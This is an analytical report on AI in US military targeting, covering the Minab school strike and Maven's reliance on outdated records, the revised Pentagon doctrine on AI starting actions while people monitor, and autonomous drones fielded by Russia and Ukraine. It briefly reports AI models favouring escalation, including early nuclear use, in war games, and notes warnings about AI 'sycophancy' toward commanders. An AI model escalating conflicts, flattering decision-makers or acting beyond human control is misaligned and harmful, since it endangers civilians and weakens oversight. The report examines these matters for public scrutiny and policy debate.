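Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. The New York Times, Reuters, CBS News, CNN and Bloomberg all report it, though some of them may have spoken to the same officials. Public satellite images independently show that any record listing the building as part of the base was wrong. Trump acknowledged in July that old intelligence was a possible cause.

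In March, investigators didn't fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. According to Bloomberg, part of the explanation is that a US government analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019, seven years before the strike, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. It is unclear whether the Maven Smart System had access to the analyst's entry.

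#### Ignored warnings

Cohen's sources said senior commanders approved strikes despite warnings in databases that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats the claim but credits CNN, so it adds no independent support.

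If the claim is right, the use of old data was a risk that commanders knowingly accepted, rather than a mistake by staff who didn't know the record was old. The commanders may still not have known that the building was a school, because a warning about a record's age doesn't reveal what has changed at the site.

#### Reliance on Maven

Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the school site as a target for the first day because military records still labelled it an IRGC facility. Staff reportedly used Maven to prepare lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours, and some at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some also expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do for Minab.

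On this account, Maven passed on a wrong label from a human-made record rather than misidentifying something in an image. People took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which would be an error of omission.

The New York Times (2026) had reported earlier, on 11 March, that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. But officials told the newspaper that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed "human error in wartime", as Klare notes. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but also says the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision.

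Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight, because they took part in the review and spoke about six months later. But they are anonymous, and officials may find it easier to blame staff for trusting software than commanders for ignoring warnings. Both explanations can also be true, since a commander in a hurry has a reason to skip a warning and to trust a list that arrives in minutes.

### What Palantir, Anthropic and Petraeus say

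Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". This is fair for a product that displays other people's records, but some users seem to have mistakenly expected Maven to find such deficiencies.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The update isn't an admission of fault, since firms often improve a product after an accident they didn't cause. It suggests that such a check was technically possible, but nobody has shown that an earlier version would have flagged the school.

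According to The New York Times, Anthropic's Claude, which Maven used at the time, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but doesn't create targets directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). If his company doesn't know either, it can't tell whether Claude needs correcting.

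David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. His account agrees with Cohen's report that commanders approved the strike, and nobody has reported that software ordered or launched it.

### Would civilian-protection staff have caught the mistake?

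The Pentagon's main policy on preventing and responding to civilian harm is Instruction 3000.17, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued in December 2023. It directs commands to plan operations in ways that reduce harm to civilians, to assess reports that a strike has hurt them, and to respond, for example by acknowledging the harm or offering condolences.

Specialists do much of this work. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90% under Hegseth's orders, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

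There is good evidence for the cuts. Senator Gillibrand gave the same percentage at a hearing in April, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence also shrank sharply. It is harder to show that the cuts caused the strike. Central Command's one remaining specialist, working nonstop for 24 hours, would have had less than a minute and a half to review each of the first day's 1,000 targets. A team of ten would have had about 14 minutes per target, enough to look at a recent satellite image and notice a playground. But a larger team might not have reviewed this target either, and commanders who bypassed other warnings might have bypassed the specialists too.

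The revised doctrine reportedly includes passages on civilian harm mitigation, but their wording is unpublished. They could help put Instruction 3000.17 into practice by specifying when staff should bring in a specialist, though they couldn't provide the specialists. It is also unclear whether Hegseth has changed the instruction itself, since the reported cuts concern personnel rather than its text.

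If a target's record lists a school as a naval building, a civilian-harm estimate may count everyone inside as military and come out too low. A rule requiring someone to confirm each target's function with recent images might have saved the children in Minab, whereas a longer section on such estimates would not have. The 2018 edition of the doctrine made this vetting optional, and the public doesn't know whether the new edition makes it compulsory.

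### What does the strike imply for systems that people only monitor?

The strike took place in February with human approval. The Pentagon didn't approve the revised doctrine until April, so the new wording on AI starting actions didn't contribute to the strike. But the case does test the safeguard officials usually cite, that a person makes the final decision.

Suppose an officer's screen shows a school's coordinates, a recommended missile and the label "IRGC facility". If the officer has no information that contradicts the label, the missile hits the school whether the officer has to approve the strike, and does, or only monitors it and doesn't object. For this kind of mistake, a second source of evidence matters more than whether the officer has to approve strikes or can only veto them.

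Monitoring could still make things worse, because a strike that goes ahead by default will happen even if nobody reads the warnings. Commanders in February reportedly had warnings and chose speed, so there is little reason to expect people in a hurry to interrupt a system that is already running.

On the other hand, software might have stopped the Minab strike when people didn't. It could hold back every target whose newest image is more than a year old until someone looks at a new image. Such a rule needs no advanced AI, and fatigue and pressure to fill a target list wouldn't affect it. But it would work only if commanders didn't have the authority to switch it off for expediency.

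One strike can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common. Nobody has published an error rate for the Iran campaign or for a comparable one without Maven. In their letter, the senators compare Minab with the US bombing of a shelter in Iraq in 1991, which killed more than 400 civilians before Maven existed. Cooper told Congress that only one of 39 alleged incidents of civilian harm in Iran matched a US strike, which would suggest that errors were rare. The UN mission disputes his account and blames US missiles for 22 more civilian deaths in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies responsibility for those deaths.

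The public also does not know what the officers who approved the target saw, how long they looked, or whether anyone opened an image taken after the wall went up. The Pentagon's investigators have interviewed the service members involved, so their unpublished report may contain the answers.

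## Does the speed of future war justify letting AI act first?

Speed is a good reason to let AI act first against incoming missiles. It is a weaker reason when the target is a mobile launcher, and hardly a reason when it is a fixed site like the compound in Minab, which planners can study for days. The revised doctrine reportedly cites the pace of future combat and rivals' progress in AI as reasons US forces may need fully autonomous systems.

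### The case for letting AI act first

An attacker can send drones and missiles faster than people can approve shots at them. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes this as an arithmetic problem, because an operator can handle only a limited number of targets a minute. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 attack drones reach 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. At 550 km/h, a drone covers the last ten kilometres to its target in about 65 seconds. If 30 arrive together and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator has time to approve shots at only six of them.

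The enemy can also jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, making a drone that has to wait for approval useless, while an autonomous one can carry on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposes fully autonomous attacks but considers this the strongest military argument for autonomy. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) describes software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that lets groups of drones find, identify and attack targets by themselves under preset rules of engagement.

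Supporters add that rivals won't wait. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy head of Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Hegseth told senators in April that "we absolutely have to stay ahead," as quoted by Good Morning America (2026).

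According to Lorber's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon's AI strategy also assumes that shorter decision cycles will be decisive in future wars. If that assumption is right, faster targeting might end a war sooner, with fewer soldiers and civilians killed. But the cycle Lorber describes runs "from sensor to commander", so a commander still makes the decision at the end. Faster analysis would shorten that cycle without any weapon firing by itself.

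Joseph Votel also supports using AI in target selection mainly because it helps with analysis. He recalled that when he was fighting terrorist groups, his staff were "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Software can help analyze that information while a person still decides on every strike.

### Is China taking people out of the loop?

China's military says the opposite in public. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The number of articles stating that a human commander has final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of them making this point rose only from about 5% to 6%.

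Lim counted phrases instead of interpreting each article, and the newspaper prints only what the leadership authorises. His figures are therefore good evidence of China's official position, but not of what its officers believe or what its engineers build.

That position also leaves room for AI to act first. One PLA Daily article, summarised in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), described human-in-the-loop command as an intermediate stage and predicted that technology would push armed forces towards human-on-the-loop command. The Pentagon's drafters reportedly foresee much the same transition.

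Chinese diplomats say at the UN that autonomous weapons must stay under human control. But a 2022 Chinese proposal would ban only weapons with five traits at once, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The weapon would have to be lethal, allow no human intervention, be impossible to stop, have indiscriminate effects and evolve in uncontrolled ways, so a drone with a working abort button would not be banned.

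China's purchases are better evidence of its plans. Lim cites a study in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found prototypes of AI for targeting and decision support. The researchers suggest that China's leaders may want such software to compensate for officers they don't fully trust. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military lists investment in automated target recognition, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

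The public evidence therefore supports the claim that China is competing hard in military AI, but it doesn't establish that China has fielded weapons that choose their own targets. Coffman may have seen classified evidence that it has. Some Chinese military writers are also wary of the technology. The South China Morning Post reports that the PLA Daily has warned of AI "sycophancy" in command decisions, meaning the software's tendency to reinforce what a commander already thinks.

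### What has Russia fielded?

Russian military doctrine gives AI a supporting role and leaves decisions to commanders, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Russia has still become much faster at striking targets. Russian software called Glaz/Groza turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes.

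At least one Russian weapon seems to go further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, a small attack drone called the V2U. Its onboard computer searches for and selects targets. The V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, so an operator could have contacted them. Those from October and November had no external link, so nobody could approve or stop an attack.

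The most alarming V2U incident is less certain. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But an operator may have been involved, because drones from the following two months still had modems and only later models lacked them.

In August 2026 The New York Times reported that an autonomous Russian drone had killed three Ukrainians the month before. Experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). CSIS had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties, so these may only be the first such deaths to be well documented.

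Russia uses simpler systems on a much larger scale. In September 2025 it reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones, which have foam and plywood airframes. An operator locks the drone onto a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, image software completes the attack. The Pentagon would probably class this as semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target.

The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* explains that some Russian drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives the operator a link that jamming can't break. The cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. Both designs can survive jamming without letting software choose whom to attack.

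CSIS also found no evidence that Russia has used the drone swarms that the manufacturer Kronshtadt has advertised since 2021. Ukrainian specialists doubt a claim that Russia's Lancet drone guided itself in the last moments of one publicised attack. Judging an adversary by what its arms makers advertise would therefore overstate its progress.

The evidence for Coffman's claim is strongest for Russia. For Iran, T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes drones that navigate by themselves under jamming, but navigating to a target is different from choosing one. Task & Purpose gives no evidence for North Korea.

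### What is confirmed about Ukraine's own autonomous strikes?

Ukraine has not officially confirmed any strike in which AI chose to kill someone. The best-known claim is about a test near Bakhmut that became public in June 2026, about two years after it took place. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing a New Scientist report, says ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers.

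A later article in Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the claim to a single drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Officially, Ukraine doesn't field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Even if the account is accurate, the test provides little evidence about whether AI can choose targets well, because a drone instructed to attack everything doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

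Ukraine's everyday use of AI is better established. The Decoder, citing CSIS research, reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, while people still make all attack decisions. That finding seems to concern Ukrainian forces, since CSIS reached a different conclusion about Russia's V2U. The finding suggests that much of the military benefit comes from software that guides a drone to a target a person has already chosen.

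Ukraine has also tested an interceptor against a Russian Shahed attack drone. An operator selected the target with one click, and software automated 95% of the engagement. The designers left the choice of target to a person even in air defence, where there is the least time to decide.

### The case against

#### Dignity and civilian risk

Human Rights Watch has long argued that a machine can't understand the value of a human life, so letting one decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity. This objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. Supporters of autonomy can reply that artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually. The objection is much stronger for a drone that hunts people than for a gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun isn't choosing people to kill.

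Human Rights Watch's argument about civilians applies more widely. In its June 2026 briefing on military AI, which doesn't cover autonomous weapons, the organisation says armed forces should run AI only at a speed and scale that its users can mentally keep up with. It also warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to how a system will behave in another. A faulty system may therefore kill people before it is withdrawn.

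Those who put speed first would answer that a slow defence also kills people, including civilians when a drone hits an apartment block. That is a good answer for air defence, but not for an attack that could wait ten minutes while someone checks for civilians.

#### Escalation

A force that reacts within seconds can also start a fight that quickly. Suppose two countries are in a tense standoff but not at war. One has programmed its air-defence radar to lock onto any drone within 20 kilometres, and the other has programmed its attack drones to strike any radar that locks onto them. A gust of wind or a navigation error carries a drone into that range. The radar locks on, the drone dives at it, and a missile battery fires at the aircraft that launched the drone. Both systems have worked as designed, and a pilot may be dead before either government knows about the drone.

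An enemy might also provoke such a reaction on purpose. ARI points out that adversaries can manipulate an autonomous system once they can predict its behaviour. It also warns that the risk of escalation is highest when communications fail, because nobody can then recall the weapon. Jamming causes such failures, so the best reason for giving a weapon autonomy is also one of the most dangerous conditions in which to use it.

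The belief that speed is decisive may make war more likely. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* reports that some Chinese writers expect AI to increase the advantage of moving first and make pre-emptive strikes easier. If both sides believe this, each has a reason to shoot early in a crisis. Nouwens writes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that AI-enabled command in China would probably raise the risk of escalation, because outsiders wouldn't understand how the PLA reached its decisions.

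Klare notes that leading AI models have favoured escalation in war games, including the early use of nuclear weapons. Those games tested how language models choose a strategy, so they are more relevant to AI that drafts campaign plans than to software that recognises a radar. None of this evidence comes from two automated forces meeting in a crisis, so any estimate of the risk is largely guesswork.

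Defensive automation is probably safer in this respect. A ship that can reliably shoot down incoming missiles has less reason to attack the launchers first, and its crew can wait to find out whether a launch was a mistake.

#### Fast strikes and slow wars

The Iran campaign only weakly supports the idea that faster targeting ends wars sooner. US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, but the bombing lasted 38 days. In 2003, US-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years.

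This comparison can't prove that speed was useless, because slower targeting might have made the Iran campaign even longer. But a war ends when one side gives up or can't continue, and an enemy may lose 1,000 buildings in a day without reaching that point, so the number of targets struck measures the targeting staff's work rather than progress toward ending the war.

### Disagreement inside the US military

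In May 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, gave the sharpest public warning from a serving commander. In Breaking Defense's *'Have to be very careful'* (2026), he called for a "reality check" and said that very few systems on the battlefield, if any, use true AI "at the edge", meaning on the weapon itself. He argued that whoever decides to use lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of war, because machines "can't be held accountable", and promised that there would "always be a human in the loop".

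In April, Bradley told lawmakers that AI and autonomy were "critical" to watching an enemy and to using force (Nextgov, *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy 'at every level,' commander says*, 2026). He can also imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided people are confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend (Toropin, *Special operations commander says while AI could determine targets, humans must be...*, 2026). That could be compatible with his promise if a person still approves each strike. For now, his command doesn't let computers order or carry out lethal actions, he told Task & Purpose (2026).

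When Toropin asked the Pentagon about Bradley's remarks, an official stressed that AI tools help troops identify targets faster, which speeds up strikes. Bradley wants proof that a system is trustworthy before troops rely on it, while Hegseth has pushed for rapid adoption and rejected suppliers' limits on lawful uses. Even if they agreed on every rule, they could still disagree about how much testing is enough.

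Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Toropin that the public often underestimates how cautious the military is with new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire and civilian deaths. Her point about incentives is fair, but commanders reportedly overrode warnings before the Minab strike because they were in a hurry.

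David Deptula distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. His test is whether commanders and operators keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person in the loop and closely follows the wording of Directive 3000.09. A crew that switches a ship's gun to automatic mode could pass this test, even though the gun then controls the last steps of the kill chain.

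His distinction is most useful for separating two ways AI can save time. The first is by supporting the kill chain. During the Iran war, AI "bots" converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, which made it easier to share with drone operators. The second is by taking over control, which removes the operator's approval. The benefit of that depends on how long approval takes compared with the rest of the process.

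### Which missions really need AI to act first?

#### Missile defence

The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. US forces have long used supervised defensive weapons for this reason. ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but it would exempt time-critical defences.

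Drones are slower than most missiles, which gives a person more time to decide. Approving each target with a click, as in the Ukrainian test, is practical against a few drones, but against 30 at once an operator might have to approve a whole group or let the system fire unless told to stop.

Requiring a human step before a weapon fires is a poor safeguard if the person taking that step doesn't know it will start an attack. After a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the US Army put its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, apparently not realising or remembering that the system would then fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy jet.

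#### Mobile launchers

Attackers have only minutes to hit a truck that fires missiles and then drives away. A munition circling ten kilometres away and flying at 50 metres per second would need 200 seconds to reach the truck. If an officer spent 30 seconds deciding before the munition set off, the strike would take 230 seconds, so removing the officer would shorten it by only 13%.

Even that delay is avoidable. The munition could fly towards the truck while the officer examines the video, and turn away if no approval arrives in time. In a passage quoted by ARI, Paul Scharre argues that in many cases a person could stay in the loop with little delay, because they would only need to authorise the target, not steer the weapon.

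Jamming is the harder problem. If the link fails after an officer has chosen the truck, terminal guidance like the Molniya's can finish the attack. If it fails before anyone has found the truck, commanders must either accept that the truck may escape or let the munition select its own target. Letting the munition select may be reasonable over open desert when the truck is about to fire at a city. It is much harder to justify in a town, where the munition might mistake a fuel lorry for a launcher and nobody could stop it.

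#### Fixed targets

The argument from speed is weakest for fixed targets such as bridges, headquarters and air bases. Planners can usually finish reviewing these long before the day of the strike. Even on the day, a few minutes of human review makes little difference, because a cruise missile flying at 880 km/h takes more than an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres.

Speed matters if a war starts by surprise and the staff need thousands of targets at once, but software can prepare target folders in advance for people to check in peacetime. An analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Leaving those people out of advance planning to save time would remove their checks from the missions that have the most time for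 them.

Human review would have caused only a short delay, even on the first day of the Iran war. Ten people could have compared every target with a recent satellite image within a day. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have waited that long.

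## Did the international press report the change accurately?

Most outlets correctly reported the main point in their articles, that AI might one day start actions while people monitor. Several headlines claimed much more, and most accounts left out either the Pentagon's replies or the document's warnings.

The Pentagon hasn't published the revised doctrine, so press accounts can be checked only against the wording Bloomberg reported, as other outlets quote it. The table compares six retellings with that wording. Two come from technology sites, RedUSERS in Argentina (*El pentágono está un paso más cerca de Skynet*, 2026) and Punto Informatico in Italy (*L'AI entra in guerra*).

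| Account | Headline in English | Future or present? | What AI does | What people do | Pentagon's reply? | Document's warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported wording | | Possible future | Starts actions | Monitor | | Yes |
| Life.ru (Russian) | Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars | Future, as a settled plan | Chooses targets (headline); starts actions (article) | Nothing (headline); observe (article) | Yes | No |
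| Sputnik (Chinese) | Media: Pentagon allows AI to play a bigger role in future military target selection | Possible future | Starts actions | Control | Yes | No |
| Amoussou (French) | USA: Pentagon revises its military targeting doctrine and strengthens the place of AI | Possible future | Starts certain steps | Supervise, and control engagement decisions | Yes | No |
| RedUSERS (Spanish) | The Pentagon is one step closer to Skynet | Possible future | Makes critical decisions | Supervise | Yes, but altered | Yes |
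| Punto Informatico (Italian) | AI goes to war: the Pentagon entrusts attacks to algorithms | Present | Starts attacks | "Mere supervision" | Yes | Yes |
| Wondrasek (English) | Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target? | Present | Starts strikes | Monitor, with a veto | No | Yes |

### The headlines

Life.ru's headline makes three changes. "Will entrust" presents a possibility as a decision, "choosing targets" gives AI the whole choice, and the headline omits the human role. The article corrects much of this. Its first paragraph describes only "a more important role" for AI, and the second adds that AI would act under human observation. Readers who see only the headline in a news feed miss these corrections.

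The Italian headline is further from the reported wording, because it is about attacks and in the present tense. Below it, Punto Informatico writes that the Pentagon has given AI the green light to enter combat. The reported passages don't permit any weapon to do anything, and a doctrine manual couldn't give that permission.

The Argentine headline mentions Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and so suggests a machine beyond anyone's control. The RedUSERS article beneath it is among the more careful ones. It keeps the conditional wording and ends its account of the document with a joking paraphrase: we may automate, it would be useful but dangerous, so let's be very careful.

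Other outlets covered the change less dramatically. The Colombian business daily La República published *El Pentágono prevé papel más importante para la IA en la definición* (2026) under Bloomberg's byline, with a headline about the Pentagon foreseeing a more important role for AI in setting targets. *US Pentagon sees a broader role of AI for setting military targets* (2026), from the financial newswire Newsquawk, is only one line long but includes the words "in the future". Both headlines are close to the title of Manson's article, which seems to have been "Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets".

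Lack of space is a poor excuse, because "Pentagon doctrine foresees AI starting actions while people monitor" has nine words, one fewer than Life.ru's Russian headline.

### How "monitoring" became "control"

In Sputnik's Chinese text, AI starts actions "under human control" (人类控制下). This makes the change sound milder than it is, because a person who controls a system can direct it, while a person who monitors it may only be able to watch it or, at most, stop it. Campaigners and many governments also use "control" for the stricter standard, and Chinese diplomats say autonomous weapons must stay under human control. A Chinese reader could conclude that the Pentagon had adopted much the same position.

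The mistake may have come from translating twice, from English into Russian and then into Chinese. Sputnik also calls the Maven Smart System a "flight control" platform, which makes little sense for software that displays targets on a map. Bloomberg Government called it a "digital mission control platform" in March. The usual Russian name for a space agency's mission control is "flight control centre", so the Chinese editors were probably working from a Russian text.

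That would also explain the word "control". The Russian *kontrol* often means checking or supervision rather than command. A Russian journalist could have correctly used it for "monitoring", and a colleague could have translated it into Chinese as "control". Two odd words are weak evidence, but this explanation doesn't assume that anyone softened the text on purpose. Life.ru avoided the problem by using *nablyudenie*, "observation".

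Amoussou gives a good translation of the key passage, in which AI starts certain steps "under the supervision" of a person in charge. His introduction is less reliable. He writes that, according to the internal documents, the change keeps the principle of human control over engagement decisions. None of the other accounts quotes such a passage from the document, and most attribute that assurance to the defence official who answered Bloomberg. Amoussou may have merged the official's reply with the document, which would turn a statement about today's tools into a rule for future ones. If the doctrine does contain the passage, however, the change is considerably more limited than most headlines implied.

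### How "actions" became "attacks"

The reported passage is about AI starting "actions", which aren't necessarily attacks. Punto Informatico presents them as attacks without evidence. It says in its opening paragraph that, until now, a rigid rule required a soldier to start every attack. The subheading that follows translates as "AI can start attacks", but the paragraph below it returns to "actions".

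Press reports also misdescribed the earlier policy. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to start each attack, and warships' guns have been able to fire by themselves since 1980.

Wondrasek makes the same two mistakes in English when he writes that the passage "ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger". The passage doesn't mention a trigger, and the assumption was already false. It would be defensible to say that the Pentagon's targeting manual now reportedly anticipates a practice that has been in use with some defensive weapons for decades.

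Wondrasek also seems to have taken his description of the monitor's job from a commentator rather than from the doctrine. He first writes, as an account of the doctrine, that a commander will supervise AI-generated recommendations and watch the area for civilians. Two paragraphs later, he credits almost the same description to Craig Douglas Albert, who wrote about monitoring in the online magazine War on the Rocks. No reported passage of the doctrine requires officers to watch for civilians, though Wondrasek's account might reassure readers that one does.

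RedUSERS writes that AI systems may in future take "critical decisions". Life.ru makes a related change in describing the present rules. According to the reported wording, people start actions today, but Life.ru writes that an operator always makes the decision. This is different because an officer can decide to strike a radar after software has started the process by nominating it, and that may be exactly the arrangement the drafters had in mind.

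### What happened to the passage on full autonomy

RedUSERS helps confirm the most striking sentence, which is about fully autonomous systems. Life.ru and Sputnik both include it, but the two Russian outlets may have shared a translation. The Spanish version in RedUSERS is also in quotation marks and has the same conditional form, but it refers to the "joint forces", which is closer to the Pentagon's vocabulary than Life.ru's "armed forces". RedUSERS also includes material that neither Russian outlet has, so it probably didn't copy them, although all three depend on Manson's article.

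One verb differs between the Spanish version, in which the armed forces may have to "adopt" such systems, and the Russian and Chinese versions, in which they may have to "begin using" them. An army can adopt a weapon by buying it and training with it, years before using it in a war.

Life.ru also uses the speed of combat and rivals' progress to explain the "necessity" of letting AI start actions under observation, although the passage it quotes just below gives them as reasons why the military may need full autonomy. The drafters may well have thought the reasons applied to both, but Sputnik gives them only for fully autonomous systems.

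Amoussou, Punto Informatico and Wondrasek all omit the sentence. This is strange in the two alarmed accounts, Punto Informatico's and Wondrasek's, because the sentence supports their case better than the passage they chose. The omission matters more in Amoussou's account, which describes a doctrine that keeps people in control without mentioning the sentence that is hardest to reconcile with that description.

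### Speed

Wondrasek quotes the aim to "increase the tempo of operations". RedUSERS reports that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it, and so shorten the operations themselves. A faster tempo doesn't guarantee shorter operations, because a force that strikes faster may also find more targets.

RedUSERS, Punto Informatico and Wondrasek all connect the new doctrine with a shorter interval between detection and attack, while Amoussou mentions only faster handling of information and preparation. Since three of the accounts mention that interval, Manson's article probably did too. This makes it more likely that the drafters wanted to save time in the final minutes before a strike, when a person could still object, as well as in planning.

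### Missing warnings and missing replies

Life.ru, Sputnik and Amoussou report the officials' replies but omit the document's own warnings about moral and legal dilemmas and the danger of relying too heavily on AI. Wondrasek reports the warnings but omits the replies, including a defence official's statement that current tools don't select or strike targets autonomously.

Accounts also differ on the doctrine's warnings. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine acknowledges the dilemmas but supplies no ethical guidelines. According to RedUSERS, it calls for clear guidelines because of them. Both can be right if the drafters asked for guidelines they didn't write, though they look negligent in the first account and careful in the second.

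RedUSERS also quotes a line that the other five omit, that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking" and proactive communication. The 2018 edition contains nearly the same words about human thinking. The drafters seem to have kept this line while adding the passages on AI that starts actions, unless somebody quoted the old edition by mistake. The Argentine site isn't reliable on every detail. It reports that a missile killed hundreds of children at the school in Iran, but the best count is 123.

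RedUSERS also turns the official's reply, which described what the Pentagon's tools do now, into a prohibition. In its version, current doctrine requires people to stay in charge of every decision, and AI "cannot" select or order attacks. Sputnik's Chinese wording has a milder form of the same problem, because 不会 can mean either that the technology doesn't select targets or that it won't.

The reports also differ on how much control they say commanders keep. Amoussou writes that commanders keep control of each engagement, Sputnik reports that they keep control of all decisions, and Life.ru reports "full control" of every decision. Control of every decision is a much larger promise than control of each strike, because it would include the choice of which objects the software ignores.

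### Does ownership explain the errors?

Russia's digital ministry helps fund Life.ru, and Sputnik belongs to the state media group Rossiya Segodnya. Both outlets have an interest in making the US military look reckless, particularly while Russia is using its own AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Life.ru's headline and both outlets' omission of the warnings are consistent with that interest.

An outlet's ownership is a reason to check its claims, but here it would have been a poor guide to which claims were wrong. Both outlets include the Pentagon's replies, which they could have cut if they only wanted to discredit the United States. Sputnik's main translation error makes the doctrine look safer than it is. Amoussou, writing in Benin with no obvious stake in the matter, left out the same warnings. The largest overstatement is in an Italian account, and the only account without the Pentagon's reply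 is on the blog of a software company that uses its articles to attract customers.

### The case for the alarmed version

The alarming headlines could still be right about the effect of the change. If a monitor can't intervene in time, the software has made the decision, whatever the monitor's role is called in the manual. If a system started 40 strikes in an hour and a monitor needed five minutes to check each one, the monitor could check only 12. "The Pentagon entrusts attacks to algorithms" would fairly describe the other 28.

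People who know the subject well have similar concerns. In May, Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind commanders' final decisions was moving so fast that it was becoming harder to cross-check. Oliverio reported that witnesses at the September congressional hearing made much the same argument. In a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News, legal experts said AI's speed raises new questions about when and how often a person needs to be involved. One of them, Gary Corn, compared the issue to choosing how fast to "run with scissors" and thought the Pentagon had chosen to sprint.

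This is a good argument about pace, but it doesn't justify the headlines. Manson and Corn were describing how US forces already work, with people still making the final call, so their concern would stand even if nobody had revised the doctrine. The argument also depends on which actions AI would start and how long a monitor would have to react, and those details are missing from every account. If the action is redirecting a camera, a late reaction does very little harm. It would be defensible to write that AI could end up choosing targets if monitors have too little time, but not to write "will entrust".

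### The case for the reassuring version

On this view, the document describes something that may happen, warns about the dangers and leaves current arrangements unchanged. The reported wording supports most of this reading because it is conditional and the drafters warn against relying on AI without oversight. Any new weapon would also still have to satisfy the Pentagon's separate policy on autonomy. Senior officers have publicly promised that people will decide, as Admiral Cooper did in a statement quoted by CSET.

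David Deptula's comments to Task & Purpose suggest another reason for calm. He noted that the US military has long used automation in weapons and targeting, and said the most important issue is whether people will continue to decide on strikes or AI systems "will be empowered" to do so. The reported passages don't settle this, so headlines announcing the outcome were premature.

The reassuring coverage is less well supported when it claims that the revised doctrine keeps people in charge. Someone who watches a system is in charge of it only if they understand what it is doing and can stop it, and no outlet quotes a passage that guarantees either. The headlines in La República and Newsquawk are more defensible because they describe a larger future role for AI without claiming that people will stay in charge.

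## Who can limit how the Pentagon uses AI in targeting?

Congress has the strongest means of limiting the Pentagon because it can write limits into law. Both chambers drafted some in 2026, but none seems to have become law by early December. Companies can refuse to supply AI for certain uses, though the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Other governments can't impose a treaty on the United States without its consent. Officials inside the Pentagon therefore still make most of the decisions.

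### What a defence act can do that doctrine can't

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, which sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Once the president signs it, the act is law and outranks both the targeting doctrine and Directive 3000.09. The defense secretary can't waive its requirements unless the act gives him that power.

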